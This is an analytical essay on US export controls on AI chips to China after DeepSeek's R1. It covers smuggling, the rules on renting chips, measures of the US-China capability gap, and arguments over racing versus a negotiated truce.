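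### Did scarcity help DeepSeek?

The strongest criticism of the controls was that they had made Chinese engineers better. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that companies with almost unlimited computing power feel less pressure to use it well, while DeepSeek could not "brute-force" its way to a good model. It predicted that China would one day make its own advanced chips, and would then have both the hardware and the efficient methods it had learned without it. Brookings agreed with the controls' defenders that the black market and remote access were serious weaknesses. It concluded that the United States should try to advance faster than China instead of holding it back.

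Scepticism about chip controls extended beyond people who wanted better relations with China. The hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies posted on its site a 2025 article for the Hinrich Foundation that also said the controls had pushed Chinese companies towards cheaper approaches that needed less advanced technology.

This is clearly true in part, as DeepSeek's workarounds for the H800's slow connections suggest. But they show only that scarcity changed what its engineers worked on. RAND replied that scarcity also limits how many experiments a company can run, and that if less computing power produced better research, poorly equipped start-ups would be leading the field. CSIS added that High-Flyer was obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed, and that every leading AI company already had a large financial incentive to cut costs. American companies could also copy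 the methods DeepSeek published and use them on far more chips.

Allen thinks that without the controls China might already have overtaken the United States, since before 2022 its companies had been spending nearly as much on data centres as American companies. Nobody can check that, but his argument about supply is more concrete. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so a chip that it did not sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one. On this account, the controls helped American companies even if they did nothing to slow DeepSeek.

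Supporters of the controls disagree about how short of chips DeepSeek was. Amodei wrote that it was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. RAND, CSIS and the Foundation for American Innovation all quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calling the chip bans his company's main problem. Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. He and Amodei could both be right if DeepSeek had enough chips for V3 but too few for what it wanted to do next. Soon after R1's release, DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it is more likely that DeepSeek had run out of computing capacity.

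But supporters can hardly credit the controls with holding DeepSeek back if the controls had barely constrained it. Marcus said more bluntly that the controls had "not been terribly successful" and that Amodei was asking for more of a policy that would help his own company. The charge of self-interest is fair, and Allen's point about supply strengthens it. It is a reason to check Amodei's figures carefully, but the arguments for banning the H20 do not depend on who makes them. Marcus was about right that the controls had not been very successful before October 2023, but in January 2025 he had no more evidence than Amodei about what tighter controls might do.

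### War, racing and a truce

These are all factual disputes about how much compute DeepSeek had, how many chips smugglers can move, and how long the controls take to work. Better records or a few years' wait could settle most of them, but not the questions of what China would do with powerful AI or whether it would agree to a deal.

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. In early February 2025 a shareholder asked him how DeepSeek would affect the company. "We are at war with China," he replied, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, and the AI race was "winner-take-all". His evidence was Chinese theft of intellectual property, fentanyl, loans to poor countries and damage to undersea cables, none of which comes from R1. He called the model's engineering "exquisite" and dismissed the idea that the Chinese only copy,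 although he also accused DeepSeek of stealing through distillation.

Sankar had begun his answer by saying that AI models were becoming cheaper and more alike. If the leading products are converging, it is hard to see why the race should have a single winner. Amodei argues that some later breakthrough will change that, but Sankar did not make that argument. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quoted Sankar's remark as an example of talk that serves companies' profits and gives them an excuse to drop safeguards. Supporting the chip controls does not require such talk. Amodei wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and he wanted China to share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

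Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, thought that even people who accept the talk of dominance should want a truce (*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, 2025). They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent who has all ten miles to go, might sensibly run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to call off the race. Goldstein and Salib doubted that China had caught up, since OpenAI had already announced o3, but they argued that if it had, that was a reason to race less.

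Suppose, to use numbers that are not theirs, that losing would be twice as bad as winning would be good, and that a truce leaves things as they are. Racing is then better than a truce only for a country with more than a two-in-three chance of winning. At even odds, both sides should prefer the truce. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, it should race, however much China wants to stop. So if the controls widen the American lead, they also weaken Washington's reason to make a deal.

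Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that the AI race has no finish line and that a bigger lead may bring ever bigger rewards. They answer that in such a race the leader has the most to gain from pressing on, while two equal rivals each gain little from a small step that the other can match. This answer seems hasty, because a government that expects rewards to grow will value the first step for the later ones it makes possible.

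Amodei also worries about two countries being equally advanced in AI, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He told ChinaTalk that neither country would then be able to slow down, whereas with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months of it making its systems safe. He thought a longer lead was not feasible, and hoped to use a two-year lead to negotiate international rules from a position of strength. This goal is much more modest than the "commanding and long-lasting lead" in his essay, though a Chinese official reading the essay might reasonably plan for the more alarming goal.

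Wright made a similar point in June 2026, when the law professor Alan Rozenshtein interviewed him for Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*. He thought Amodei sincerely believed in a contest between democracies and autocracies, unlike people in Silicon Valley who mention China mainly to fend off regulation. But he was not sure Amodei saw how unstable the end of the race could be, when the country behind might attack first. Rozenshtein replied that even extreme hawks would welcome cooperation if it were possible, but that it is hard to build institutions that make it possible.

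Goldstein and Salib propose a laboratory that the two countries would run jointly, with equal control and shared profits. It would have to stay ahead of every other laboratory, or each government would suspect the other of racing in secret. They think inspectors could detect a secret effort because the most powerful systems will need large, conspicuous facilities. They cite the New START nuclear treaty as a precedent, though they admit that its verification broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Their plan, like the chip controls, therefore depends on the most powerful systems needing a lot of hardware. If Marcus is right that a few hundred chips might one day be enough, governments will find it very hard to keep those chips from a rival or to check that it is not building such systems.

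Even if inspection worked, Amodei would still fear what an authoritarian government with a record of human rights violations and aggression abroad would do once it matched the United States in AI. He told ChinaTalk that his view would be completely different if China had liberalised, and added that he was not a China expert. Wright doubts that Beijing wants to impose its system on others. DeepSeek's chip purchases are not evidence for either view. Amodei had also heard that an American delegation on AI safety found little interest in cooperation from China. But the United States was restricting China's access to chips at the time, so this is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a better offer.

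## How the two readings fared in 2025 and 2026

The Foundation for American Innovation had said the chip controls would take two to three years from October 2023 to make a clear difference. By the end of that period, in October 2026, the best Chinese models were closer to the American ones than R1 had been. This seems to support Wright, although the controls in those years were not the ones their supporters had asked for. Washington tightened them in one respect, soon reversed that change, and until November 2026 let Chinese companies rent chips they could not legally buy.

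### What became of the controls

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, as several defenders of the controls had urged. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an improved version of the H100. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at Biden's National Security Council, called this record "incoherent" in a 2026 interview with Mallaby, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He thought the H200 deal could give China about as much computing power as its own factories produce in a year, depending on how many chips China ordered. Few or none of the chips had arrived when he spoke.

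The worldwide licensing rule that Biden issued a week before leaving office was never really put into practice. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau did not formally rescind most of the rule until 19 November 2026.

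Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent access to chips they could not buy. McGuire said DeepSeek could legally train its V4 model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's machines. He saw some sense in allowing this while AI was weaker, since an American company can cut off a customer's access to rented chips but cannot take back chips it has sold. By 2026 he thought it was a serious loophole.

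The rule of 19 November closes much of it. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 rates just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The cluster of 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 would have been 2.7 times the limit. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the bureau fears that chips sent there will end up in China. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule can have had little effect on any model released in 2026.

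### The gap in days, points and hours

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag in days. He takes the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as well. R1 was 130 days behind at its release, counting from the day in September 2024 when OpenAI released a preview of o1. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in the summer of 2026, was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November.

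The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Three Chinese models are too few to establish a smooth trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was just 71 days behind in 2024, before R1 existed, so the lag varies widely from one release to the next. Raschka also leaves out Chinese models whose weights are not public, which could make China look further behind than it is. He notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which could hide part of the American lead.

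Other measures also put the gap at a few months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open models with closed ones, which is close to comparing China with the United States because the best open models are Chinese. It reports an average lag of about four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and a lag of 4.4 months on data from the research group METR. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. For open models, it was doubling faster, every 3.9 months.

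Bloomberg Intelligence put China's AI gap with the US at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth on Artificial Analysis's main index, three points behind the best American model, Park (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper *ETNews*.

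The gap has been much wider in some skills. In July, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). That gap may not have lasted, since Park reported three months later that a DeepSeek model had come second overall in Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity ranking. The two tests are different, so we can't use them to measure how much Chinese models improved in between.

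Scores also don't measure what people do with the models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from another Chinese company, can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. If they are right, China has gained more since January 2025 than the fall from 130 days to 64 suggests, and the panic over R1 came about a year and a half too early.

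Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but now has doubts, which he dates to DeepSeek's success. He told McGuire that a lead of three to six months hardly matters, because a country could gain more than that by putting AI to use faster. McGuire agreed that speed of use matters but said it could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. He expected the controls to hurt more as the best models needed ever more chips. Dario Amodei had hoped for a lead of about two years, which the United States does not have by any of these measures.

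### Why the gap stayed narrow

If Chinese researchers kept up mainly by being more efficient, Brookings was right that researchers can learn from scarcity, and tightening the controls looks like the "fool's errand" that Wright and Echols called it. Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese companies as leaner, while American ones spend heavily on computing to get the best possible performance. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). That is about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. It would be surprising for a company with hardly any chips to build a model that large, although the parameter count is weak evidence of training costs if the model uses only a small share of its parameters at a time, as V3 does.

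McGuire said that the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba both describe their companies as short of computing power, and he took this as proof that the controls were working. DeepSeek has also lost its place at the front of Chinese AI, and a chip shortage might set a small company back in this way. Mallaby instead attributed the decline to DeepSeek being a hedge fund's side project that larger companies such as Alibaba have overtaken. The shortage is probably real, but nobody has shown how much of DeepSeek's slower progress it explains.

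The smuggling of Nvidia's most advanced chips into China is no longer in doubt. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied it. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "regretfully" he did believe it was happening. The admission is more credible because it went against his commercial interests. He blamed a supply chain in which the chips pass to "our customers' customers' customer", and said Nvidia had complied with the law. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia stopped selling to one buyer, Megaspeed, after Megaspeed blocked some inspections. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

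Huang gave no figure for the total. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short summary of SemiAnalysis's work, says the firm estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips. At the roughly $20,000 per chip implied by Amodei's figures for DeepSeek, they would be worth $15 billion to $20 billion. Amodei had argued in January 2025 that smugglers who could hide $1 billion of trade would struggle to hide $10 billion. This is a rough calculation from a single estimate, but it would have to be far too high for him to have been right.

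Smuggling on that scale supports both sides of the argument. Supporters of the controls have always said the chips matter, and buyers would not go to such trouble for chips they could easily do without. But if a million chips can get through, Paul Triolo had good reason to doubt that the controls were feasible.

China's own chips probably explain the least so far. McGuire's comparison, in which a single H200 deal might match a year of Chinese production, suggests that China's chip industry is still small. He also points out that five companies, all in the United States or allied countries, make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment. If Chinese chips had closed the gap, that would have clearly supported the critics who predicted that the controls would speed up China's chip industry.

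Distillation may also explain part of the narrow gap. Some people at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of it when R1 came out, but test scores cannot show how much of a later model's progress came from copying.

Distillation makes R1 less impressive as a Chinese achievement, but it does little to strengthen the case for chip controls. A company that can learn from its rival's products needs less computing power to stay close behind, and chip controls do not stop it from querying those products. But China would find it hard to take the lead this way, because it would depend on its rivals' models.

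Strict controls have not had a fair trial, which would need a few years in which Chinese companies could not buy, rent or smuggle powerful American chips in quantity. The H800 was legal until October 2023, the H20 was legal for most of the time after that, and renting was legal until November 2026. Supporters can therefore say that nobody has tried their policy. Critics can answer that controls have leaked for four years under two presidents, and that no other kind is available. The critics' answer is stronger for smuggling, which depends on thousands of hidden transactions, than for renting, which one rule may largely end. Even now the test is not clean, because China may start receiving H200s just as it loses access to rented chips.

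### *The God Test* and "But China!"

Wright did not base his case on the narrow gap. *The God Test*, published in June 2026, treats AI as a threshold in the history of life, and its title refers to a test a god might set, in which people can save themselves only by behaving better. *Adopt AI or Die?*, a sceptical review in The New Republic, opens by comparing this idea to Pascal's wager. Wright's political argument is more practical. He argues that no country can protect itself alone from an AI-designed biological weapon or a program that spreads around the world by hacking, much as he and Echols had argued about Manus.

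Wright thinks a two-word talking point, "But China!", stands in the way. According to the podcast Sinica, he considers it the talking point most likely to lead people astray. People use it against proposed rules for AI companies, arguing that the rules would slow the United States down and let China win. In his interview with Rozenshtein, Wright answered that slowing down is "a feature, not a bug", since people need time to adapt to lost jobs and new dangers.

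A narrow gap makes it harder to win support for regulating American AI companies. If China is three months behind, a rule that delays those companies by three months would let China catch up, and anyone who fears that will oppose the rule. But if the gap is narrow mainly because Chinese companies distill American models, they would slow down when the Americans did. An official who believes this should therefore worry less about regulation at home.

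Wright accepts that the United States and China would have to know far more about each other's AI projects than they did about each other's nuclear weapons. Formal inspections would not be enough, so he also wants what he calls "organic transparency", which is what countries learn about each other when their scientists, business people and performers mix. He told Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve* that Americans could be fairly sure during the Cold War that Britain and France were not preparing anything against them, partly because so many people travelled and did business between the countries.

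Britain and France were also allies, so it is hard to tell how much of that confidence came from contact and how much from having no reason to fight. Contact would probably reveal a large programme sooner or later, but it would be less likely to reveal a capability that one company's model had gained last month. It would also pass know-how to China, which the China hawks want to prevent. Wright concedes that economic engagement has downsides when it happens too fast. Labenz mentioned a more technical possibility, chips that report their location and whether they are training or running a model, but said that it still needs serious engineering.

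Rozenshtein objected that hawks already agree cooperation would be good. He said the nuclear strategists of the early Cold War would have been glad to befriend the Soviet Union and get rid of the bombs, but they could not, so they planned for rivalry. He wanted to know which institutions would make cooperation last and stop either side from cheating. The book seemed to him to argue for a kind of world government.

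Wright prefers "global governance", which he wants to keep as decentralised as possible. He said that a world government that turned totalitarian would be worse than a national one, because no rival would be left to check it. He also said that the United States and China could do a lot between themselves. He had discussed the case against global governance earlier that month with Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, in *The US-China AI Race* (2026). When Rozenshtein asked again how to get there, Wright said that people are born with a bias towards their own side, and that no deal of the necessary size is possible until they learn to see things from other points of view.

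Wright told Labenz that most people in China believe the chip controls exist simply to keep their country down, and that American officials need to plan for that belief whether or not it is fair. With Rozenshtein, he imagined a Martian deciding which country it would least like to see dominate AI. He said the Martian might notice that China has not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the United States has done so about once per presidency, counting only attacks that broke international law.

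This is a good reply to people who take American restraint for granted. It is weaker as a forecast, because for most of those years China could not have attacked many countries and got away with it. The American record may only show what a country does when nobody can stop it, which would support Wright's preference that neither side should dominate. None of this answers Rozenshtein, though. Understanding why Beijing feels threatened might make an agreement possible, but the two governments would still need a way to catch each other cheating.

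### The last stage of a race

Wright also worries, as he had discussed with Hendrycks, that the country behind might attack as a race nears its end. This worry rests on the idea that AI will speed up its own development, so that a lead of two or three months could become enormous. Wright does not know whether this is true, but he thinks the danger exists as long as both governments believe it.

In the METR figures, with a doubling time of 5.5 months and a lag of 4.4 months, the follower can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader can. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, the leader could handle tasks about 21 times as long as the follower could (2^4.4). Mallaby's view that a few months hardly matter now is therefore compatible with Wright's view that the same few months might one day look like defeat.

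Labenz gave the opposing case as he understood it from people at Anthropic. In this view, making very powerful AI safe will be difficult and will probably require help from AI itself. A company that is ahead at that point can pause and be careful, so it should build up its lead now. Labenz thought they were hoping for perhaps three to six months to do this, in 2028 or 2029, and considered the odds poor. Wright replied that the plan invites China to attack during those months. He said that if the task is so delicate, it makes more sense to slow down earlier and use the time to work out an agreement. He admitted that his own plan, which needs a reconciliation with China, also leaves little room for error.

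Wright had been harsher about Amodei earlier in the year, when Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models without explicit guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On NonZero, Wright gave Amodei "great credit" for standing up to the Trump administration, but called his strategy of dominating China with superior AI "completely bonkers" because it could lead to bombed data centres, an invasion of Taiwan and nuclear war. He also pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to release models until it was confident they were safe that same week. Its chief scientist had said such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

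Wright predicted in November 2024 that racing would make companies cut corners on safety, and this is a very direct example. But the competitors who worry Anthropic most are American, so a truce with China would not remove the pressure on it.

In April Wright responded to Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was better than any earlier model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Huang had suggested that the United States and China discuss the danger. Schneider answered that no dialogue would stop states from wanting to hack each other, and that this was not like a pandemic, which threatens everyone. Wright (2026) disagreed in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, arguing that this danger, like a pandemic, does threaten everyone. He warned that a terrorist group might get hold of a self-replicating AI hacker, or that one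 government might mistake a computer failure for the start of an attack and hit back.

Schneider is surely right about spying. Wright's two cases are different, because neither government would want them to happen, and rivals sometimes agree on ways to avoid accidents. Wright was more struck by a ChinaTalk episode in which two former Biden officials, Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer, discussed Mythos at length without mentioning any possible treaty or agreement. They briefly discussed international norms, which they doubted would help, and agreed that staying ahead was important.

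He contrasted them with Richard Nixon, who signed a treaty limiting missile defences because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Wright grants that AI is a harder case because cyberattacks are often harder to trace than nuclear missiles, so a government may not know whom to punish or whether its rival has kept its word.
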